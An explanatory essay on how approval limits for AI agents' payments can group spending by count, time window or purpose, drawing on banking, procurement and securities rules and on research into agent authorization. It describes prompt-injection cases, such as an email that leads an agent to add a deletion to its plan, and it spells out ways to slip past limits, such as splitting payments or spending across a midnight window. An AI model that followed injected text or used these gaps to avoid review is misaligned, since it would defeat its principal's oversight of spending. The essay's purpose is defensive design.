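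Counting helps as much in this example as it could in any example of the same size. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for four payments and one change, a count cap can reduce the worst total by at most a third compared with a single amount cap, and the drop from 24 to 16 is exactly a third. When the four payments are equal, the two caps perform equally well. In batches of 16 to 64 simulated bank payments, with up to a quarter of the recipients open to change, counting reduced the combined worst-case totals by 16% to 17%. The reduction was 2.7% in a set of controlled payment scenarios that kept their original sequences and allowed one change. These figures come from worst-case calculations, not records of attacks.

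The result concerns approved alternatives and not splitting, since all the amounts are fixed in advance. But it involves the same trade-off between missed cases and unnecessary requests. To get below 16 without better information, the company would have to stop some approved plans and ask the payer again. The trade-off exists because the payment service cannot verify which plan is current. A limit on project costs has a similar weakness when the software can read the supplier and the amount but not the project.

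### When the conclusion follows

The argument for a single total considers every concern a principal could have. A real principal has only a few, and the rule has to match only those. The general claim therefore holds only if the grouping key matches the principal's concern imperfectly and the agent's acts can vary in that key independently of the concern.

Suppose these conditions hold and the principal cares about projects. A rule leaves no gap only if all payments for the same project have the same key, and it avoids adding unrelated payments only if all payments with the same key are for the same project. A key that doesn't group payments exactly by project will therefore wrongly separate or wrongly join at least one pair. When each payment in that pair can be $3,000, the agent may fail to request approval when it should, or request it needlessly.

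The agent's freedom to vary its acts matters because two different groupings, such as by supplier and by project, can sort payments identically in practice. If the company buys all its migration work from one firm and nothing else from that firm, grouping by supplier gives the right total. If one firm supplied everything, the agent could not spread the migration over several suppliers, so the rule would miss nothing, but it would count the catering towards the migration. An agent with only $4,000 to spend can never reach a $5,000 limit, so neither error can happen.

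The proof shows that some sequence of acts would produce an error, but not how often such a sequence occurs in an agent's ordinary work, since that depends on the company.

| Premise | What the algebra proves | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading a total | With n groups, up to nL can pass without a request | How many groups the agent can use, and whether it can divide payments |
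| Rewarding splitting | A limit that exempts small payments leaves a way to avoid review | Whether agents, or the people directing them, actually split payments |
| Linking close acts | No separate groups can respect closeness along a chain whose ends are far apart | Whether the agent's acts form such chains |
| A single total | Only one total covers every possible concern | How much routine spending would count towards it |

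Whether the key matches the principal's concern is also an empirical question, and sometimes the match is exact. If the agent pays from a single account and the principal cares only about how much money leaves it in total, the principal can set the limit on the account's running total. Splitting a payment between days, suppliers or projects doesn't reduce that total, so it doesn't get around the limit. It is also correct to count the catering and the migration together, because both take money out of the account.

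If all six payments came from this account, the total would pass $5,000 at P3 and reach $12,200 at P6. The agent would ask for approval at each of the last four payments, and the principal would want all four requests. The request at the 34th routine purchase would also be right.

A limit on an account's total spending works only if the agent has no other way to lose the company's money. If the agent can also use a second account with its own $5,000 limit, it can spend $10,000 without asking for approval. If it can sign contracts, it could commit the company to pay $50,000 later from an account that the limit doesn't cover. The principal must also care only about the total. Someone who would want to hear about $3,000 going to a fraudster, but not about $3,000 spent on servers, cares about something the total doesn't measure.

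## Grouping by time

A total that never falls will eventually pass any limit, as it did for the agent with 40 routine purchases a day. Companies avoid this by letting old payments drop out of the total, usually by counting only what the agent spent in a recent period. Payments are also easy to group by time, because each one already has a timestamp and nobody has to judge what it was for.

### Four rules and what each lets through

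A *calendar window* adds up payments made in the current day, week or month and resets to zero when the next one starts. A *rolling window* of length Δ covers the period Δ before each new payment, so each old payment drops out of the total once it is older than Δ. A *refilling allowance*, which engineers call a token bucket, holds at most B dollars. Each payment reduces the allowance, and the system adds r dollars a day until it is full again. The agent asks for approval whenever a payment is larger than the remaining allowance. A *total since the last approval* resets to zero each time a person approves a request, however much time has passed.

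If the limit is L per calendar day, the agent can spend L just before midnight and another L just after it, for a total of 2L within minutes without approval. A seven-day period that starts at noon overlaps eight calendar days, so the agent can spend up to 8L in that period.

A rolling window of 24 hours removes the problem at midnight. When the agent makes its last payment without asking in any 24-hour period, the total for the previous 24 hours is at most L, and that total includes all the earlier payments it made without asking in that period. So the agent can spend at most L without asking in any 24 hours, and at most 7L in a week. It can come close to the weekly maximum without doing anything unusual. If it pays $4,900 every morning, it spends $34,300 in a week and never asks.

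With a refilling allowance, the agent starts any period of length T with at most B and gains at most rT during it, so it can spend at most B + rT without asking for approval. With an allowance of $5,000 that refills at $5,000 a day, the agent can therefore spend up to $10,000 in a day. To keep spending in every 24-hour period within $5,000, the company could set both B and the daily refill at $2,500, but the agent would then have to ask about any single payment above $2,500.

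A total since the last approval sets the tightest bound, because the agent can never spend more than L between approvals, however long it waits. It also suits routine work better than a total that never resets. The agent with 40 daily purchases of $150 would ask for approval at every 34th purchase, or slightly more than once a day.

| Rule | Most that can pass without a request in 24 hours | In seven days |
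|---|---|---|
| Calendar day, limit L | 2L | 8L |
| Rolling 24 hours, limit L | L | 7L |
| Allowance of B, refilling at r a day | B + r | B + 7r |
| Total since the last approval, limit L | L | L |

Resetting the total at each approval is weak because one approval clears everything before it. A person who approves the 34th purchase sees a request for $150, but also removes $4,950 of earlier purchases from the total. If the request doesn't list those purchases, nobody has reviewed them. An unrelated approval has the same effect. If the principal had approved a $6,000 rent payment on Monday evening, the total for the migration would have reset to zero before P3.

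### The six payments again

| Rule | Payments that need a request |
|---|---|
| Calendar day, $5,000 | None |
| Rolling 24 hours, $5,000 | P4 |
| Calendar week, $5,000 | P3, P4, P5, P6 |
| Allowance of $5,000, refilling at $1,000 a day | P3, P5 |
| Total since the last approval, $5,000 | P3, P6 |
| A group of exactly the four migration payments | P3, P6 |

If the agent totals spending by calendar day, the largest total is Monday's $4,700, so it never asks for approval. With a rolling 24-hour total, it asks only about the catering. With a weekly total, spending reaches $6,600 at P3 and stays above the limit, so the agent asks about the migration in time, but also asks about the catering and the support renewal.

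The weekly result depends on the day the work starts. If the same payments began on a Sunday and the company's week began on a Monday, P1 and P2 would belong to the previous week. The new week's total would be $3,100 after P3 and P4, and would first pass $5,000 at P5, the support renewal. A rolling seven-day window gives the same four requests whatever day the work starts.

The allowance holds about $1,342 when P3 arrives, so the agent has to ask. The table's result assumes that approved payments don't draw on the allowance. In that case, the allowance has refilled enough by Friday to cover P6, so the principal doesn't hear about the last part of the migration. If approved payments do draw on the allowance and it can fall below zero, the agent asks at each of the last four payments, as it does with a weekly total.

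If the agent goes by the total since the last approval, it makes exactly the right requests, but by luck. At P6 the total is $5,600, of which $4,000 is for the catering and the support renewal. If the catering had cost $500 instead of $1,200, the total would have been $4,900 and the agent would not have asked for approval.

### How long the period should be

If an agent spends steadily at s dollars a day, a rolling window of Δ days contains about sΔ dollars of spending. The agent asks for approval only when sΔ is more than the limit L, so a limit on spending per period works as a limit on the rate of spending, L/Δ dollars a day.

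If a company spends $500 a day on routine purchases and sets a $5,000 limit, the window can be up to ten days long before routine spending alone triggers approval requests. An $8,200 project that adds $1,000 a day raises spending to $1,500 a day, so the agent will ask for approval if the window is longer than three and a third days. Any window between those two lengths catches the project without flagging routine spending. If the same project is spread over 82 days at $100 a day, the window has to be between about eight and a third days and ten, and a slightly busy week could trigger a request even without a project.

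Grouping by time therefore works best for projects that make the agent spend much faster than usual, and does little about equally expensive projects that run slowly.

### What products count

Stripe, a payment processor, lets a customer require a second person's approval for refunds, payouts, transfers and some other actions. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a rule can have conditions on the amount, who is acting and the number of requests in a given period. The condition on who is acting can select requests made with an agent's credentials. Stripe also supplies default rules for six kinds of action by agents, including refunds and outbound payments, and the customer can change or delete these rules.

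The rate condition counts requests, and none of the three conditions adds up the amounts. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $5,000 or for more than three payments in a day. The agent can still spend $15,000 a day without approval by making three payments of $5,000. The six payments would all pass, because none is above $5,000 and the agent never makes more than two in a day.

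Joining the conditions with "and" instead of "or" would make the rule much weaker, because a large payment would then need approval only if the agent had also been making frequent requests. The company has to put the conditions in a single rule, since Stripe allows only one active rule to apply to an action.

A reviewer has 14 days to respond before a request expires, and Stripe completes an approved action automatically. A company that keeps its own weekly total must therefore decide whether to count a payment in the week it was requested or the week the money leaves.

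In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a system that adds up an agent's spending. In their tests, an agent pays for each request it makes to a data service. No payment can exceed $10, and the software refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $100. They prove that these rules limit the damage in each budget window. The proof covers one window at a time, so an agent could still spend up to $200 around midnight.

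The experiments also show that a daily budget does not distinguish normal spending from overspending. Across six scenarios, the agent spent $550 without the limits and $400 with them, which Uddin and colleagues report as a 27.3% reduction. But $100 of the $150 difference comes from the scenario they label "normal", in which the agent made 20 requests at $10 each and the software refused the last ten. The other $50 comes from the scenario they designed to test overspending. The payments were simulated, and the tests show that the software applies the budget correctly, but they provide little evidence about whether it refuses the right payments.

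Ripple's *Policy concepts* describes rolling limits for cryptocurrency wallets. A customer can cap each transaction, the total within a sliding period, the total that may ever leave the wallet, or all three. As old transactions fall outside the period, they make room for new ones. Each limit covers one asset in one wallet, so a customer with ten wallets has to set ten limits, which together allow ten times as much as one.

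Ripple's system rejects a transaction that exceeds a limit before any human approver sees it, so the limit is not an approval limit in the sense used here. The customer cannot edit the limit and has to delete it and create a new one to allow a larger payment. APEX also refuses payments without asking anyone. Counting unrelated payments toward one total does more harm when software refuses payments than when it asks for approval, because legitimate payments fail instead of prompting an unnecessary question.

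GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, caps how much its customers' agents can use each calendar month. When usage reaches the cap, GitLab pauses the agents for everyone on the subscription until the next month starts or a billing manager raises the cap. GitLab warns that usage may slightly exceed the cap because it updates the usage figures periodically.

### Agents that work faster or slower than the window

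If the total is d seconds out of date, an agent that spends s dollars a second can exceed such a cap by up to sd dollars before the software detects it. With a one-minute delay, a person who makes one $50 transfer a minute can exceed the cap by about $50, while an agent that makes ten such transfers a second can exceed it by $30,000.

When people did the spending, companies set limits over periods such as a day or a month. An employee might make a dozen purchases in a day, which gives a colleague some chance to notice a problem before the daily limit is used up. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, describes an agent that acts much faster. A marketing analyst tells the agent to reallocate an advertising budget so that more people click on the adverts. The agent turns this one instruction into hundreds of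 calls within seconds, pausing campaigns, adjusting bids and transferring funds.

Suppose 300 of those calls are transfers of $50 each. With a $5,000 daily limit, the first 100 go through almost at once, before anybody could react. The agent must then request approval for each of the other 200, and for any later transfer until midnight. If the work crosses midnight, a calendar window also allows another $5,000 within seconds.

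Shortening the window doesn't help much by itself. A limit of $5,000 a day is the same average rate as $3.47 a minute, and hardly any real payment is that small. A refilling allowance limits bursts better. If it holds $500 and refills at $4,500 a day, at most $5,000 can pass in any 24 hours, but only about $500 in any ten seconds, so the agent has to ask after ten transfers instead of 100. But it also has to ask about any payment above $500, including all six in the example.

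Fast agents can also make several calls at once. If two calls read the same total before either updates it, both may pass even though together they exceed the limit. APEX avoids much of this risk by handling payments through a single database on one machine, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not reproduce how requests compete in a system spread over many machines.

In South's other example, an agent spends days or weeks preparing for a new employee's arrival by ordering hardware, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefit programmes. If it spends $2,000 in each of three weeks, the total is $6,000, but the agent never has to request approval under a limit of $5,000 per seven-day window. A 21-day window would include the full $6,000, along with everything else the agent bought in those three weeks.

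South concludes that fast agents need limits that people set in advance, such as a budget and a list of approved targets, and that the service receiving the calls should enforce them. In the slower case, an exceptional item such as a large signing bonus would go to the right manager while the agent continues with the rest. Both examples are hypothetical, but any company whose agent does both kinds of work faces the same problem, because no single time window is short enough for the advertising task and long enough for the new employee.

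### Cash reports in the United States

Banks in the United States have added up customers' cash transactions by day for decades, and there is much more evidence about how that works. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury began requiring reports on cash transactions above $10,000 in 1972. In 1987 it also required banks to add transactions together, because some customers were splitting them to avoid the reports.

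Under 31 CFR 1010.313 (eCFR, *Aggregation*), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash coming in and cash going out separately, and counts all its domestic branches together. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so deposits of $4,000 each on Friday night, Saturday and Sunday add up to $12,000 on Monday. The period over which the bank adds transactions together therefore depends on its business hours, and is longest when the bank has been closed.

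The condition about knowledge matters when several people act for one firm. In one ruling, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Each agent knew only about their own transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN started from what the institution as a whole knows. A company with several AI agents faces the same question of whose knowledge counts, and a shared limit has little effect unless some system tracks what all of them have spent.

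In 2020 the Treasury proposed requiring reports on certain cryptocurrency transactions that totaled more than $10,000 in 24 hours, rather than in one business day. The proposal never took effect, and FinCEN withdrew it in October 2026 (The Block, *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule*, 2026).

#### The offence of structuring

A daily total misses deposits that someone spreads over several days. Congress addressed this with a separate offence, 31 U.S.C. 5324 (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*), which bars anyone from causing a bank to fail to file a report in order to evade the reporting requirement. The offence depends on the person's purpose, so it can cover transactions that are too far apart for the daily total. Banks must also file suspicious activity reports on transactions that someone appears to have split to avoid a report.

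The penalty is up to five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a 12-month period. The longer sentence can therefore depend on a time window, though the basic offence does not.

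This combination is only a partial model for approval limits. A ban on deliberate splitting could deter an employee from telling an agent to keep every payment under $5,000, but it would not prevent splitting that nobody intended. Proving purpose also takes time, and an approval limit has to work before the next payment. For one kind of question, US securities regulators replaced a test of purpose with a time period.

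#### How many reports, and who reads them

GAO counted about 167 million currency transaction reports for fiscal years 2014 to 2023. The yearly number had grown by about 62% since 2002. It reached 20.5 million in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), and about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026).

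From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the reports from those years. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. GAO also included several of those systems in its count for 2023, and found that agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports that year.

Adding transactions together makes some reports harder to use. Investigators told GAO that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions, which prevents investigators from following the money. One bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties. The rule also creates work for banks before they know whether they will need to file a report, since a person who brings in a small sum may return with more. Some banks record who brings in the cash for every transaction, others start at about $500, and three large banks GAO interviewed do so only above $10,000.

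The reports may still be useful despite these figures. In GAO's survey, nearly all the agencies with direct access used them and considered them important. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in 66.8% of the tax authority's criminal investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one such report. In nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a report for less than $20,000. A suspect's appearance in a report doesn't prove that the report helped, but it suggests that a much higher threshold would remove some reports that investigators now have.

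A bank files a report without waiting for anyone to read it, but an approval request holds up the payment, so a company could not tolerate people opening only one request in twenty. The share of unread reports is therefore weak evidence of how many approval requests would be unnecessary, but it does show that a simple daily total can trigger far more reports than their recipients can read.

Part of the growth may come from inflation. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. An approval limit can also become too low as prices rise, and this can happen much sooner if the company gives the agent more work.

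#### The threshold in 2026

As of August 2026, the regulation still set the threshold at $10,000, and none of the proposals to raise it had taken effect by mid-September. A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter that FinCEN's latest proposed rules left the thresholds unchanged.

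FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the administration was moving towards looser requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer.

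In some places, the threshold has gone down. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order for businesses such as currency exchanges and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico. From 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, they must report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 as well as larger ones. FinCEN also encourages them to report transactions that someone seems to have split to stay below $1,000, so the lower threshold has not removed the need to look for splitting.

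## Grouping by purpose

A company can apply an approval limit by grouping an agent's calls by purpose. Calls count together when they serve the same goal, regardless of when the agent makes them, who receives the money or which budget it comes from. The offence of structuring similarly depends on why someone made the deposits, so it can cover deposits made weeks apart.

In the six-payments example, the goal is the migration, so the agent asks for approval at P3 ($6,600) and P6 ($8,200), but not for the catering or the support renewal. Using the total since the last approval led to the same two requests by luck, whereas grouping by purpose leads to them because it adds up the spending the principal cares about.

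Grouping by purpose is still hard to use because goals are part of larger goals, and one payment can serve several of them. A payment record also includes a timestamp, a payee and an account number but no purpose, so somebody has to supply one.

### Goals within goals

The company is migrating to lower its costs, and it wants lower costs because they are good for the company. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, each answer to "why?" leads to another "why?" At the level of the whole company, the catering and the support renewal have the same purpose as the servers.

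| Goal | Payments that serve it | Total | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the new servers running | P1, P3 | $4,300 | None |
| The migration | P1, P2, P3, P6 | $8,200 | P3, P6 |
| Keeping the company's systems working | P1, P2, P3, P5, P6 | $11,000 | P3, P5, P6 |
| Running the company | All six | $12,200 | P3, P4, P5, P6 |

Each row correctly describes what the agent was doing. An agent that could choose its own level after acting could choose the first row and never ask for approval.

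One way to find the right level is to ask which payments the agent would still make if the company dropped the goal. Without the migration, nobody would pay to transfer the data or remove the old hardware, but the meeting would still need catering. This test excludes P4 and P5 from the migration. It doesn't show that the migration is the right goal to use, because the same test would group every payment under the goal of keeping the company running. The migration differs from a broad goal such as lowering costs because a director could approve or cancel it in a single decision. A company could therefore set the level at whatever its managers approve as a whole, and record that level before the work starts.

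### One payment for two goals

Suppose the staff training, P2, also counts towards a security certificate that the company needs. Dividing the cost between the two goals can delay a request for approval, even if the split seems fair. If the company assigns a quarter of the $2,300 to the migration, the total at P3 is only $4,875. The agent then first asks for approval on Friday, when only the removal of the old hardware is left to pay for.

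Counting the full $2,300 towards both goals avoids the delay. The totals for all goals then add up to more than the company has spent. That would be an error in its accounts, but it does no harm when the totals are only used to decide when to ask for approval. However, a purchase that many projects share, such as a software licence, raises every project's total and may cause several unnecessary requests.

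### The user's instruction

The principal's instruction to the agent is the most direct evidence of a purpose. The principal controls its wording, and an attacker who hides text in an invoice cannot change it.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that uses the user's instruction to decide which calls a service should accept. Each service receives the instruction and has a language model translate it, once, into the call the service should expect. If a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance figure so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100, but a payment of $101 prompts a question to the user.

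This is stricter than a spending cap. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a cap of $500 per transaction doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100. In their tests, the services accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had altered. But the researchers assume the instruction is unambiguous and the user has reviewed it carefully. The results therefore show that the services can check calls against a clear instruction, but provide little evidence of how well they would handle instructions as people usually write them.

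Wang and colleagues argue that real instructions are rarely precise enough to check an agent's calls against. "Fix this bug", for example, leaves most decisions open. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions lets whoever wrote the file decide the purpose. Only the user knows some of the missing information, so a better model could not recover it from the prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for a wider scope than the user intended.

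A clear instruction may also cover too much or too little to count as one action under an approval limit. If the principal says "pay our suppliers", one instruction covers all six payments. If an employee tells the agent on Monday to rent the servers and book the training, on Tuesday to transfer the data, and on Friday to remove the old hardware, the totals per instruction are $4,700, $1,900 and $1,600. The agent follows each instruction faithfully but never asks for approval, because each total is below the limit.

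### A task identifier

The company could instead open a project number for the migration and require it on every payment. Software can compare numbers exactly, and three separate instructions can share one number. Whoever issues and assigns the numbers controls which payments are grouped together. If the agent picks the number from a list, it might file P6 under office maintenance, as a reasonable bookkeeper might.

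The total has to cover the whole project, not just one agent's spending. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that permits the purchase of one item. The main agent delegates the task to two others and allows each to buy one, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Two agents with separate limits could overspend on the migration in the same way. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving part of a shared limit before each purchase, with the check and the reservation done in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot claim the same remaining amount.

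Failures also make grouping harder. Software often reuses a request's identifier when it resends the request, so that the receiving service can recognise the repeat. This works if the request is unchanged. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, in which it changes the request, splits it or switches to another tool. The new calls then no longer carry the old identifier.

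Suppose P2 times out, and the agent books the training with two other providers for $1,150 each. If the software removes P2 from the total as a failed payment, and the replacement payments lack the project number, the migration total at P3 is only $4,300, so the agent doesn't ask for approval until P6. The agent was only trying to recover from an error and didn't intend to split anything.

If the replacements do carry the number, the total at P3 is $6,600, as it was originally. But a timeout shows only that no answer came back, not that P2 failed. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of such a request and reserving its share of the limit until the service confirms the outcome. The migration total then reaches $5,850 at the first replacement, and the agent asks for approval on Monday. That is earlier than necessary if P2 failed, but if P2 went through, the principal can stop the company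 from paying for the same training twice.

The company can have software outside the agent attach the project number to every call the agent makes during a task, so the number stays the same when the agent makes a new plan. This works well for an agent that does one task at a time. But if the agent's task is to pay every invoice that arrives, the software would attach the same number to the payments for the migration and the catering.

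### The agent's own plan

An agent's plan is usually the best source of information about what it will do next, so a system could start there. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this even though it treats the agent as untrusted. The agent lists the calls it plans to make, and a separate program works out the smallest set of permissions that covers them. The user approves any permission the agent doesn't already have, and a checker blocks every call that the granted permissions don't cover.

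To find the smallest set, Zhu and colleagues give each permission v a cost, based on how many operations it allows. The program minimises

Σ cost(v)·x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects the permission and 0 if it doesn't, on condition that every planned call has at least one selected permission that covers it. The choice is less obvious than it sounds. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) criticises Zhu and colleagues for not discussing whether the best set is unique. If it is not, the cost formula or the solver picks one of several minimal sets without the user knowing that there was a choice.

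Zhu and colleagues show how the system can catch a change of plan. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. Deleting requires a wider permission than reading, so the user sees a request for full access to the mailbox and can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues don't guarantee that MiniScope will stop an agent that changes its plan within permissions it already has, for instance by making the same call with different details. Once a user allowed payments, MiniScope would let the agent change the amount or recipient, or make a hundred more payments. It groups permissions by plan but doesn't add up what the agent does with them.

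The idea is easy to extend to amounts. If the agent's plan on Monday morning lists all four migration payments, software can compare the $8,200 total with the limit before P1, when the principal can still cancel the project at no cost. With a running total, the principal gets the first request after the company has spent $4,700.

But the agent writes the plan, and it may not know on Monday that the old hardware will need removing, or it may plan one stage at a time and submit several small plans. A company that approves plans should therefore also keep the running total for the project. If the principal approved a plan for $6,600, P6 would take the project past the approved amount, and the agent would have to ask again.

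The plan may also go further than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang observe that a plan can need every permission it includes even though a less intrusive plan would work just as well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose tools with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. A principal who sees only the agent's preferred plan can judge whether its consequences are acceptable, but can't tell whether the task requires that plan.

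When one agent delegates work to another, agents may help set the limits that restrain them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system in which an agent that hands over a subtask also proposes how much authority the sub-agent should have. The system fixes a ceiling for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool results, so text that an attacker has planted in those files cannot raise it. A company could likewise set a project's expected cost from the principal's request alone, before the agent opens any invoices.

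### Another model's judgement

A company could also have a second model read each proposed call and decide what it is for. The company chooses this model and its instructions, but anyone who can write text that the model reads, such as a supplier describing an item on an invoice, can also influence its answer.

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. A model extracts the user's goals from the conversation and scores each proposed call from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal. The system blocks a call only if its scores add up to zero. Jia and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. Under the strongest attack they tried, the defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks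 the agent completed from 50.08% to 69.79%. In the banking tasks, attackers still succeeded 6.25% of the time. The researchers ran each task only once, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o.

These results concern whether a call is relevant, but applying an approval limit requires knowing which other calls it belongs with. All six payments contribute to "pay our suppliers", so all six would pass a relevance check. Adding up the scores also hides the difference between a payment that serves one goal well and one that serves several goals slightly. Zhou and Zhang note that contributing to a task is not the same as having authority for it.

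Jia and colleagues also give an example in which the goal comes from outside the user's prompt. A user says "complete my to-do list", and a tool returns the list, which includes paying an electricity bill. The model has to accept the bill as part of the user's purpose, even though someone else may have been able to edit the list.

In *MasDrift* (2026), a test of whether groups of agents stay within their authority, a model compares a pending call with the authorised scope and classifies it as "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch". If the model fails to classify the call, the system records "uncertain" and doesn't treat the failure as permission. An "uncertain" category would also suit an approval limit. If a model put P4 in that category and the company counted uncertain payments towards the migration, the total at P4 would be $7,800. The agent would make one unnecessary approval request, which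 is a small drawback compared with forcing the model to guess.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on how accurately models make such judgements. They asked five models to choose the minimal permissions for a plan and compared the answers with those of their own program. The answers from the three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) matched the program's in 70–83% of cases, and those from the two open models in 20–34%. Newer models may do better, but this task had an exact answer that a program could compute, and there is often no exact answer to what a payment is for.

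Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach because a hidden instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the model that checks it, and because judging models become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. As of April 2026, none of the 21 products they surveyed used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They treat this as evidence that the method is not reliable enough, but it could equally reflect cost or novelty.

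### Dividing a government purchase

Governments have tried for decades to stop officials from splitting a purchase to keep it below a threshold. US federal agencies may use simplified procedures for purchases up to $350,000 and even simpler ones up to $15,000. These thresholds rose from $250,000 and $10,000 on 1 October 2025, according to GSA, which buys for much of the federal government.

The government rewrote its acquisition rules in 2025. Part 13 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers noncommercial goods and services, now forbids officials from dividing requirements worth more than the $350,000 threshold "merely to permit use of the procedures in this part". Part 12 has a similar sentence for commercial purchases. According to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the old Part 13 also named the lower threshold, and separately forbade dividing a purchase to avoid the requirements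 that apply above that lower threshold. The new sentence in Part 13 mentions only the $350,000 threshold.

The wording may change again. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, virtually all agencies have adopted the new text as a departure from the formal regulation, which the government is now amending. The White House budget office has announced the first of three releases of proposed rules (OMB, 2026).

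The US rule contains two tests of purpose. "Requirements" refers to what the agency needs, so officials have to add up purchases that meet the same need. "Merely" refers to the official's reason for dividing a purchase. An official who divides one for a genuine reason, such as a delay in funding, doesn't break the rule even if the parts fall below the threshold. An AI agent that pays invoices one by one because they arrive that way wouldn't break it either.

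Article 5 of EU Directive 2014/24, the main European law on public purchasing, relies less on motive. It forbids an authority from choosing a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of escaping the directive. But it also forbids subdividing a purchase "with the effect" of escaping the directive unless the authority has objective reasons, so an official who splits a purchase innocently still has to justify the split.

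The directive also specifies much of the arithmetic. If an authority awards a project in lots, it has to add up their values. For recurring purchases, it uses either the value of similar contracts over the previous 12 months or its estimate for the next 12. This rule covers activities with no natural end, such as the support renewal in P5. A unit that is independently responsible for its own purchasing, such as a school, may usually count its purchases separately, so the level at which purchases are added together depends on who has the power to decide.

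The EU's Court of Justice decides whether several contracts belong to one project by examining their economic and technical function. In 2012 it ruled against Germany over a town that had divided the architects' work on a public hall into stages and valued each stage separately. The town had spread the renovation over several years for budgetary reasons, but the court found that the stages served a single function. By the same reasoning, P6 belongs to the migration even though it comes later, from another supplier and another budget.

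Auditors rarely find a written admission that an official evaded a threshold, so they start from records. They often search for purchases by one buyer from one supplier within a few days that together exceed the threshold, then read the files and ask the buyer to explain. With a $5,000 threshold and a three-day period, this search would find P1, P2 and P5, which all went to supplier A and total $7,500. It would include the unrelated support renewal and miss both the data transfer and the hardware removal. The search is useful for choosing which files to read, but a company that used it as its grouping rule would get the wrong group.

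### One offering of securities or two

US securities law used to have a more detailed test of purpose but has largely abandoned it. A company that sells shares or other securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Exemptions have conditions, such as a ban on public advertising or a limit on the number of buyers without a certain level of wealth or experience. A company might avoid registration by presenting one offering as two, so the SEC would "integrate" offerings it considered to be one.

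From 1962, the SEC used five factors to decide. They translate fairly well into payments, if "the same time" means the same day.

| SEC factor | Equivalent for payments | P6 and the earlier migration payments | P4 and the earlier migration payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan of financing | Single plan | Yes | No |
| Same class of securities | Same kind of purchase | No | No |
| About the same time | Same day | No | Yes |
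| Same type of consideration | Same form of payment | Yes | Yes |
| Same general purpose | Same purpose | Yes | No |

P6 satisfies three factors and P4 satisfies two, but the SEC never said how many were enough or how much weight each one had, so companies and their lawyers could not predict the result. Many relied instead on a safe harbour, a rule that guaranteed separate treatment for offerings six months apart. That was a long wait for a young company that needed money several times a year.

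In November 2020, the SEC voted three to two to adopt a package of changes that included a new Rule 152, which took effect in March 2021. Under the rule's general principle, a company's offerings count as separate if it can show that each one is registered or qualifies for an exemption by itself. If an exemption prohibits public advertising, for example, the company must reasonably believe that it didn't find the buyers in that offering through advertising, or that it already had a substantive relationship with them. Offerings more than 30 days apart also count as separate, though a private offering that follows an advertised one must still meet this condition about buyers.

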